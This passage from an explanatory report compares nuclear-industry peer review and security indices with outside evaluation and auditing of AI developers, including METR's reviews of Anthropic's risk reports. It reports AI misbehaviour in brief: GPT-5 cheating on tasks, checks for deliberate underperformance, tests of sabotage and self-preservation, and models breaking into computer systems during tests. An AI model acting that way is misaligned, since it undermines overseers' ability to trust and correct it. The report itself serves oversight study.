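Later figures are consistent with his view. Claims Journal reported that American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent in the three years to 2010. The oil spill commission found that automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen significantly and that the rate of collective radiation accidents was a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO reports that the median plant's capability factor, a related measure of the share of possible output a plant can deliver, was above 93 per cent at the end of 2024.

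These are before-and-after comparisons, and over the same period the NRC's oversight also changed, operators gained experience, and utilities had a commercial reason to keep their reactors running. There is no control group either, since every American operator has been a member from the start.

The effect of INPO's targeted campaigns is also hard to measure. In 2016 it noticed a rise in events caused by weak basic skills among control room operators, so over the next two years it made more than 20 visits to sites that were contributing to the trend. It reports that performance then improved and stayed better. That may well be due to the visits, but some sites would probably have improved anyway, because INPO picked them when they were doing unusually badly.

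A stronger test would check whether stations with poor grades later had more serious events than stations with good grades. Outside researchers cannot run this test without the grades.

### The case for secrecy

INPO's main argument for confidentiality is that evaluators need to hear the truth. A maintenance worker who tells a visiting peer about a shortcut helps the plant, as long as the remark doesn't end up in court or on the news. INPO tells members to keep its reports within their own organisations and out of litigation, and not to use them for competitive advantage. If the reports were public, lawyers would probably review them before release, and the wording would soon resemble that of the IAEA's press releases.

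Privacy may also make the criticism harsher. Jim von Suskil, an executive at the utility NRG Energy, told Claims Journal that chief executives at the meeting were "really challenged by their peers" about their decisions and results. Those peers run similar plants and can recognize an excuse. In public, the same executives might defend one another, since criticism of one plant would reflect on the whole industry.

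The fear of revealing weaknesses is a strong reason to keep security reviews secret. It matters less for operators' reviews of each other, because knowing that a pump is poorly maintained would be of little use to a thief.

Confidential reviews can also spread knowledge widely. INPO removes the site's name from useful lessons and posts them on a private website for members. Operators must report events to INPO, within six working days in urgent cases. Every member must act on the recommendations in INPO's most important event reports. The IAEA's security database, by contrast, holds only good practices.

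### The case against it

The public cannot tell whether better grades reflect real improvement or collusion. If INPO's board, which consists mostly of the chief executives of the companies INPO grades, wanted gentler grades, the result would be more 1s, fewer 4s and cheerful statements about record performance, just as it would be if the plants had improved. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it, and has criticized both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

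INPO's statements about its goal of halving the number of "consequential events", which it regards as precursors of more serious ones, show how little outsiders can verify. INPO's account for the NRC report, dated January 2025, describes the goal as "proving to be challenging". A year later, Place told Gallier that the industry was making very good progress and had beaten its annual target every year. Both may be true, since an industry can beat modest early targets and still struggle to reach the final one, but neither source gives the annual figures needed to check.

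People who live near a station graded 4 have a stronger complaint, because the utility's competitors and the plant's insurer know it is poorly run and the residents do not.

There are some safeguards against collusion. The NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its own ratings. NEIL loses money if a plant with an undeserved 1 has an expensive failure, which gives its staff a reason to notice lenient grades, although the utilities also own NEIL. INPO has an advisory council of people from outside the industry, but it can only advise.

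INPO could answer part of the criticism without naming any plants. The oil spill commission published the approximate spread of grades in 2011, and INPO could do the same every year, along with the number of events it counts and how that number has changed. Outsiders could then see whether grades were rising while events were not falling, though residents would still learn nothing about their own station.

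### Why the ratings have force

Plenty of industries have associations that write standards, and many members ignore them. INPO's circumstances are unusual in several ways.

INPO has a regulator behind it. Bill Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill commission, told Reuters that a similar body "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" could fill the gap in accountability among drillers, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). His commission's final report describes what can happen without that backing. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later, after the banks had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices, and called it fundamentally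 flawed. American electric utilities likewise avoided federal rules on toxic coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of the waste. Many of these utilities were the same kind of company that had accepted INPO's demands at their nuclear plants.

The members also share an insurer, NEIL, and have almost no alternative to it. Captive International (2019) quoted a ratings agency's view that NEIL underwrites essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities. A utility that left INPO would have to notify NEIL and show that it had equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss withdrawing its cover. As of 2011, no member had tried to leave. NEIL can also charge each member up to ten times its annual premium if it needs more money. It had not done so as of 2019, but a disaster at one company's plant could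 cost all the others money.

The most important condition is that an accident at any plant hurts the whole industry. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," Morris told Claims Journal. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American industry stopped expanding for about three decades. The companies had shared this risk before the accident too, but that was not enough to make them cooperate, and they worked in isolation until the accident convinced them to change.

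INPO also had an easier task than a similar body would have in many other industries. Its members run a fairly small number of fixed sites with similar technology, and have few trade secrets that a visiting engineer could steal. Oil companies are more varied and compete more directly, and the official in charge of offshore regulation warned the commission that companies might not want rivals' staff to see their equipment.

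Outside the United States these conditions are weaker. WANO's members answer to many different regulators, and foreign stations in the Atlanta centre follow INPO's rules on oversight voluntarily. Politics also interferes. Several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine, and American export controls have reduced what INPO shares with WANO.

Start-ups designing small reactors are now testing the model in the United States, because their investors expect them to protect their intellectual property. Place told Gallier that INPO was drafting non-disclosure agreements so it could talk to some of them. He said it had had little contact with others, many of which are developing very small reactors. He wants the start-ups to understand that a serious event at any plant, including one of theirs, would create problems for the whole industry.

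## How outsiders review and audit AI companies

No association of AI companies visits its members every two years or grades them in front of their rivals, as INPO does with nuclear plant operators. Outsiders usually assess an AI company because it has invited them, much as a government invites an IAEA security mission. Until late 2025, they mostly tested a single model shortly before its release and learned little about the company that built it.

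### Testing a model before release

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has tested models for their developers since 2023, when it examined GPT-4 and Claude. It mainly measures how much a model can do without human help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, the latest from September 2026. METR worked with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic, on 12 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without an invitation because the developers publish the weights. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

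Governments test models too. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. They measured its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. The British institute isn't a regulator. It relies on companies' cooperation and cannot block a release.

Testers have to consider that a model may be doing badly on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, it had another AI system read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that this helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back, and also caught it cheating on many tasks. OpenAI then answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The answers gave METR information that testing alone could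 not, but they were the company's own statements.

Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies typically give assessors access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that the companies can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. The host of an IPPAS mission has similar power, but the IAEA publishes the guidelines, so outsiders at least know what the host was allowed to decide.

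### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, the closest AI developers have yet come to peer review. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so the other could complete the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies published their results simultaneously that August.

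The scenarios covered abuse by users, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with a user who is wrong), sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, meaning none appeared to pursue harmful aims of its own. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with abuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer when unsure, while its own models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

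The two companies had the expertise that makes peer review valuable, and each knew what to look for because it had seen similar faults in its own models. But they tested products that were already on sale, and neither sent staff to watch how the other trained its models, guarded its weights or decided that a model was ready for release. An INPO team, by contrast, spends two weeks on site observing how a nuclear plant operates.

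The exchange was also public, whereas INPO's criticism stays within the industry. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, gives a reason for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. She often talks to researchers who read rival companies' reports for practical help and find too little detail in them. A nuclear operator can look up an anonymous account of another plant's mistake on INPO's members' website, while an AI developer usually has to wait until a competitor publishes one.

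### Reviewing a company's own case

Since October 2025 METR has also reviewed arguments companies make about their own safety. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and explains why. METR reads a fuller version than the public gets and publishes its opinion.

The first of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, and both organisations revised their documents during the process. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received non-public material, which it combined with its own measurements of the model.

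METR's review of May 2026 was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to be much help in judging the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

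METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but assessed the argument for it separately. This is useful because a company that reaches the right answer by a poor method may get the next one wrong.

METR has tried a similar exercise with several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. Customers never see these agents, so tests of released products would miss them.

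### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, covered February to July and ran to 186 pages. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) outlines the company's case. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It thought that the misalignment it knew about would cause little harm, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it had failed to find was very unlikely. It also thought that monitoring and other barriers would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave. Anthropic listed ways it could be wrong. For example, models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, or might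 recognize tests more often than it thought.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

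This agreement was rather uncomfortable, like calling a plutonium store safe because no local burglar is strong enough to open the door. That may be true, but it is little evidence that the door is strong. AI models gain new capabilities every few months, and Anthropic itself listed as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could warn the public of this, but the public still could not examine the examples.

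The reviewers also could not check the report against Anthropic's records, so they had to assume that the company had described its monitoring, tests and incidents correctly. A developer can be honestly mistaken about such things. According to the same blog post, Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for misuse, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A reader of an earlier internal report could not have found that gap, because nobody at the company knew about it.

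Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but says that none of its conclusions changed. But if a company blocked a review, the public would probably never know it existed.

### Evaluators inside the company

That month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish but can still require them to redact non-public information. In return, METR may say whether Anthropic has redacted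 anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

The first results came on 5 November. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster research could bring dangerous capabilities before safeguards can adapt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

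A companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the new arrangement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

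Nuclear hosts keep findings secret mainly so that thieves and saboteurs can't use them, whereas Anthropic's stated concern was its competitors. Anthropic could reply that helping rivals move faster is dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same, and readers can't tell which motive is the real one.

One example suggests how much a careful summary can leave out. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and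 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

Preparing for outside review can also help a company find its own mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and disclosed three. It then began assembling transcripts for METR and noticed a set that its search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these contained a fourth case. The staff at Sandia who spent a year preparing for IAEA reviewers may have had similar experiences.

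### Who pays the evaluators

METR can refuse payment because it is small and gets its money elsewhere. Larger evaluation teams need someone to fund them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would also place evaluators inside the company to attack its models in tests, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

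Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in, or depend on, the company they evaluate. Accenture is so large that one client's fees may hardly affect it, but Faculty, the specialist business within Accenture that leads the project, may come to depend on Anthropic much more.

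Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Each arrangement is therefore still negotiated privately, even if the terms have become more generous. The pooled fund that Anthropic says it would prefer could work somewhat like the funding of INPO, which comes from dues paid by all the companies it grades. An evaluator funded this way would not depend on any single company, though it would still depend on the industry.

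### From evaluation to audit

Brundage and colleagues want to replace such bargains with audits. They define frontier AI auditing as a third party rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information.

The audit would cover the whole organisation, since a company can pass every test of its models and still have careless managers or poorly guarded computers. Auditors would need to interview staff and have access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use, and governance documents. Companies worry about leaks, so some auditors might read sensitive material only on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

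Audits differ in how much trust they deserve. One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), ranging from time-limited audits of a single system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception.

| Level | What the auditors do | What others can conclude | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a system for a limited time, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly how that system behaves, if the company's information is right | Frontier AI generally, as a baseline |
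| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | More about the company as a whole | Companies closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and assess the full range of systems, processes and risks | More again, with less room for error or concealment | Nobody yet; it needs further research and pilots |
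| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, by methods that a dishonest company could not fool | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Nobody yet; it needs further research and pilots |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. METR's October review probably fell below even that, because the reviewers read the company's account and tested nothing themselves. The November assessment seems closer to AAL-2. At AAL-1, a company that wanted to mislead its auditor might well succeed, so even an honest audit at that level gives limited reassurance.

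An audit's conclusions may also become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Periodic reviews would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. Automated checks would monitor the rest, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger another review.

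Much of the proposal is meant to stop companies from buying lenient verdicts. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. People would have to wait before moving from an audit firm to an AI company or vice versa. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, like the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

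The proposal is less settled on how to fund audits. Brundage and colleagues say that people should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and suggest that philanthropists, investors and insurers help pay for independent checks on the audits. Some of the co-authors also have an interest in the outcome, because they work at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI systems and could grow if the proposal were widely adopted.

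Cotra doubts that the field is ready for audits. An auditor needs a precise claim to verify, and she finds companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI far too vague to confirm or refute. No one has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on the benchmarks. She would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could join in, and everyone could tell competent evaluators from merely friendly ones.

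Her objection is much stronger for some risks than for others. An auditor can check how many employees can copy a model's weights, or whether a company ran the tests it promised. Nuclear reviewers have done comparable work for decades. But no auditor can verify a claim that a model has no hidden goals, because nobody agrees on what would count as proof. Brundage and colleagues partly accept this, since they treat the two highest levels as research projects.

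Published evidence can also be incomplete. Cotra admits that METR withheld its prompts and code from an otherwise detailed investigation in August 2026. A few weeks after she wrote this, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules now deal with outside assessment of frontier developers, and only the one from Illinois compels an audit.

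The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks promise to have qualified independent evaluators test them, in addition to their own tests. A company may skip the outside test if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been assessed, or if it has made a genuine effort to find a qualified evaluator and failed. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code thus comes close to requiring outside tests of models, but these tests are much narrower than an audit of the company.

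California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies its main requirements to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it, but the law does not require them to use any. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual audits.

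Amendments have brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, but does not require them to hire an auditor.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. It is the first state law to require an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as the most notable addition to a template shared with the other two states. LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*, also lists rules on the auditor's access, reporting results and keeping records. Companies must publish a redacted version of the audit report, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' announcement of the law.

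The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums are small for companies that earn billions, so if the law works, it will probably be because companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a bad report.

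Under SB 315, as in California, a developer writes its own safety framework. The auditor assesses compliance with the law, so much of the audit may consist of checking whether the company wrote the required documents and did what it promised in them. A developer that promises less could therefore pass more easily. Nuclear regulation has a similar weakness when a state assumes an attacker who is too weak, but there the government, not the operator, sets the standard.

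American companies have also made a looser pledge. Anthropic says that the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. By that description, a company might meet the pledge by having an evaluator run a few tests for a week.

### Compared with an IAEA mission

| | IPPAS mission | METR's October 2026 review | Illinois audit, from 2028 |
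|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The host state asks for it | Anthropic engaged METR | The law requires it, but the company retains the auditor |
| Scope | Modules and sites that the host selects | One section of one risk report | Compliance with the act |
| Access | Documents, interviews and site visits, within limits set by the host | Anthropic's internal report | Subject to rules in the act |
| Report | Belongs to the host, which may publish it | METR published it; Anthropic could have vetoed it | The company must publish a redacted version |
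| Follow-up | Recommended after three to five years, if the host asks again | No fixed date | Every year |

The IAEA's reviewers see more than METR's did in October, because they walk around the site and can compare what a manager says with what a guard does. METR's six evaluators inside Anthropic have now gone further than most IPPAS teams, which stay for two weeks and may never learn how long the armed response takes to arrive. Nuclear reviewers still have a great advantage because governments have agreed on a convention and detailed recommendations that define good practice. METR has no such texts, so it has to judge largely by its own expertise whether a company has done enough.

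What the public learns depends largely on who owns the report. The IAEA's recommendations to the United States stayed with the government, whereas METR said publicly that Anthropic's report was inadequate. Publication may make companies more careful about what they show reviewers, and an engineer might tell an IPPAS expert something she would withhold from an evaluator who publishes. So far, though, Anthropic has responded to published criticism by giving METR more access.

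AI reviews are also much more frequent. METR published six reviews or assessments of Anthropic alone in the 13 months to November 2026, while the United States went 11 years between IPPAS missions. Nuclear sites change slowly enough that a gap of several years is tolerable, but a review of AI models from July provides little information about those in use the following spring.

An IPPAS follow-up team has a formal duty to check what became of the IAEA's recommendations, but nobody has that duty for METR's. However, METR published its May 2026 advice that Anthropic survey more staff and ask more precise questions, so readers can check the company's later reports to see whether it followed the advice.

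## How the NTI Nuclear Security Index turns public rules into a ranking

METR's sharpest criticism of Anthropic was based on a report that the company chose to show it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), by contrast, scores countries for its Nuclear Security Index from public information, whether or not their governments cooperate. According to NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology*, which explains how the 2023 edition worked, the index aims to prompt governments to improve their policies and to encourage international debate about the risks. Economist Impact, a research firm in the same group as The Economist magazine, collected and scored the data. NTI has published seven editions since January 2012, the latest in September 2026.

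### Three rankings and five categories

The index consists of three rankings. The first concerns theft and covers the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material. The second covers the 154 countries and areas with less or none, since thieves could hide stolen material there or move it through. The third covers 48 countries and areas with facilities where sabotage could cause a serious release of radiation. In 2023 these facilities included power reactors, larger research reactors, reprocessing plants and some spent fuel pools.

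NTI builds all three rankings from the same five categories but weights the categories differently in each. The table gives the 2023 weights as percentages of the overall score.

| Category | Theft, 22 countries with material | Theft, countries without material | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and sites | 19 | not used | 5 |
| Security and control measures | 27 | not used | 30 |
| Global norms | 19 | 45 | 23 |
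| Domestic commitments and capacity | 19 | 30 | 23 |
| Risk environment | 16 | 25 | 19 |

The rules on guards, stock-keeping, staff vetting and computer security all fall under the category of security and control measures, which makes up just over a quarter of the score for a country with weapons-usable material. The rest depends on how much material the country has, which agreements it has joined, whether its regulator is independent, and how stable and honest its institutions are.

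### From a legal text to a score

Each category contains several indicators, and each indicator contains one or more subindicators, which are questions a researcher can usually answer from documents. The 2023 theft ranking for countries with material had 74 subindicators in 21 indicators.

Economist Impact used yes-or-no questions wherever possible. One was whether a country's regulations or licence conditions require nuclear sites to protect against cyberattack. A yes earned one point and a no earned nothing. A general law on critical infrastructure earned no credit unless it specifically included nuclear facilities. NTI prefers yes-or-no questions because a different team reading the same regulations should arrive at the same score.

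Other subindicators have several grades. On the one for number of sites, a country with 100 or more sites holding weapons-usable material gets 0 points, and a country with a single site gets 3. Hosting an IAEA security mission is scored from 0 to 5. A country that has never hosted one earns 1 point for publicly requesting it, and a country that publishes the full report earns all 5.

Economist Impact then calculates the overall score in four steps:

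1. Indicator score = (points earned ÷ points available) × 100
2. Category score = the sum of each indicator score × its weight
3. Normalised category score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score), put on a scale of 0 to 100
4. Overall score = the sum of each normalised category score × its weight

Australia's 2023 score shows the last step. Australia scored 94 for quantities and sites, 89 for security measures, 96 for global norms, 100 for domestic commitments and 89 for its risk environment. The average, using the weights in the table, is 93.

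Normalisation can make one country's score depend on the others. If the lowest score in a category is 20 and the highest is 90, a country with 55 gets a normalised score of 50. If the leader then improved to 100, that country would drop to 44 without having changed anything. In NTI's worked example for Australia, the lowest value was 0 and the highest 100, so this step made no difference. NTI also warns that a score of 100 means full marks on its criteria, not perfect security.

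### What a new regulation is worth

Consider a hypothetical country with weapons-usable material at two sites and an overall score of 68. Its regulations tell the sites to protect their computers but contain few details. The government then issues a new regulation that requires regular cybersecurity assessments, a plan for responding to attacks and an awareness programme for staff. These are the country's points on the cybersecurity indicator before and after, on the 2023 scales:

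| Subindicator | Points available | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity is mandatory | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Management of sensitive digital assets | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyberattacks in the design basis threat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity assessments | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Incident response plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Awareness programme | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 7 |

The cybersecurity indicator score rises from 37.5 to 87.5. The indicator counts for 16 per cent of its category, so the category score rises by 8 points. The category counts for 27 per cent of the total, so the overall score rises by about 2.2, to 70.2 (assuming that normalisation changes nothing, as for Australia). That could move the country up several places in the middle of the table. By comparison, NTI reported that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points between 2020 and 2023, the first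 such fall in the history of the index.

On the day the regulation takes effect, the two sites have the same computers, passwords and staff as the day before, and no one has yet carried out an assessment. The country keeps its points even if the operators later treat the awareness programme as a formality. Conversely, an operator that has voluntarily run strict assessments every year adds nothing to its country's score until the government makes them compulsory.

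The extra points still have some value as evidence of security. A regulator with a rule can demand to see the assessment and penalise an operator that has not done it, so the sites will probably be somewhat better protected a few years later. But NTI awards the points once the rule exists, and it cannot observe whether protection improves.

### How much each answer counts

The 2023 weights came from discussions between NTI, Economist Impact and an international panel of nuclear security experts. Multiplying the weights together gives each indicator's share of the total score in the theft ranking for countries with nuclear material.

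| Indicator | Share of the overall score, per cent |
|---|---|
| Independent regulatory agency | 7.8 |
| Quantities of material | 7.1 |
| On-site physical protection | 5.4 |
| International assurances, including IAEA missions | 5.1 |
| Insider threat prevention | 4.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 4.3 |

A single yes-or-no question about the regulator's independence counted for more than all the rules on physical protection at the sites, and almost twice as much as all six cybersecurity subindicators together. In the sabotage ranking it was worth nearly 10 points out of 100. The panel may have had good reason to rate independence highly, since a regulator that answers to officials friendly with the operators may not enforce any of the other rules. But it is odd to give so much weight to a question that allows no intermediate grades.

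Some weights are almost accidental. NTI adds up the points within each indicator, so a question with four points available counts four times as much as a yes-or-no question. The researchers noticed this when they scored the threat from terrorists and criminals, and they gave the yes-or-no question about domestic terrorism a value of 0 or 8 so that it would still matter alongside three others scored from 0 to 4. For voluntary commitments, they listed nine but capped the score at six, so a country can skip a few without losing points.

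Factors that security managers cannot change, such as the number of sites that hold weapons-usable material, can also lower a country's rank. Counting sites is reasonable because more sites give thieves more targets, but a low rank might not mean that the country's guards perform poorly.

NTI's spreadsheet lets anyone test how much the weights matter by counting all categories equally, counting all indicators equally, or entering their own weights. Counting categories equally would have changed Australia's 2023 score by less than a point. For countries that score unevenly across the index, results depend more on the weights.

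### Checking the data and rescoring the past

Before publishing the 2023 edition, NTI sent preliminary scores to all 49 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or relevant facilities. They had three and a half months to dispute the scores and offer evidence, including details of regulations that were not public. Twenty-six replied officially.

Only ten of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material replied to the data check, and the United Kingdom was the only one of the nine nuclear-armed countries to do so. The check therefore worked best for countries whose public information was already fairly good, and worst for those with the largest stocks and the most secrets. Where a government did supply unpublished details, its score may depend partly on its own claims.

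NTI (2012) had to correct the first edition of its index because of a small error in scoring Norway's quantity of weapons-usable material, which had also made Norway's overall ranking wrong.

NTI changes its questions with each edition, so it also rescores earlier editions with the new questions, using the information researchers would have had at the time. For example, the 2023 edition added a point for joining INFCIRC/908, an international commitment on insider threats. A country that joined in 2017 also received the point in the rescored results for 2018 and 2020. Without rescoring, a country might seem to have improved only because NTI had added a question that suited it.

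When the researchers back-scored earlier years and could not establish whether a rule already existed, they asked the government or made what NTI calls reasonable assumptions. Back-scoring can also change a country's past scores, so a figure quoted from the original 2012 report cannot be compared with a score in the current spreadsheet.

### The 2026 results

In the September 2026 edition, NTI (2026) found that nuclear security conditions had deteriorated dramatically in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. Russia's score fell mainly because it had suspended international cooperation and was producing more of the material.

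The United States had the largest fall NTI has recorded for any country or area between two editions. It too had suspended cooperation, but the biggest cause was that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had lost some of its independence. In 2025 the White House required independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit significant draft rules for its review, and President Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners.

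This is the reverse of the hypothetical country's case. The United States lost many points after a change in Washington that need not have affected any guards or alarms. The fall may be a useful early warning, because a regulator under political pressure might tolerate weak security long before outsiders could see the results. But the NRC oversees civil plants, while most American weapons-usable material is held by the Department of Energy and the military, which have their own rules. The fall is therefore better evidence about future security at power stations than about the security of the plutonium stock.

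NTI reported slow or stalled progress in most other countries, and no progress in strengthening regulators and technical institutions. Twelve countries went against the trend by improving at home and helping other countries.

The answers to single questions are often more informative than the ranks. NTI (2026) picked out several for the 50 countries and areas that have weapons-usable material or relevant facilities:

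- 26 require employees at nuclear facilities to report suspicious activity.
- 12 require cybersecurity assessments every year.
- 33 provide for joint exercises between a site's guards and outside forces such as the police, and 21 do so annually.

The first figure is the most worrying because, according to NTI, insiders have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. A government that reads the figure learns which rule it lacks, and that 26 others have written one.

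Countries now get additional credit for rules that require regular tests of security plans. This moves the index a little closer to measuring performance, since a site that has to test its plan may find that the plan does not work. The 2026 edition also has new questions about reprocessing spent fuel and thoroughly revised ones on cybersecurity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative now maps armed conflict and violent demonstrations and scores events by how close they came to nuclear facilities, which is one of the few parts of the index that concerns particular places.

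### Why NTI scores rules

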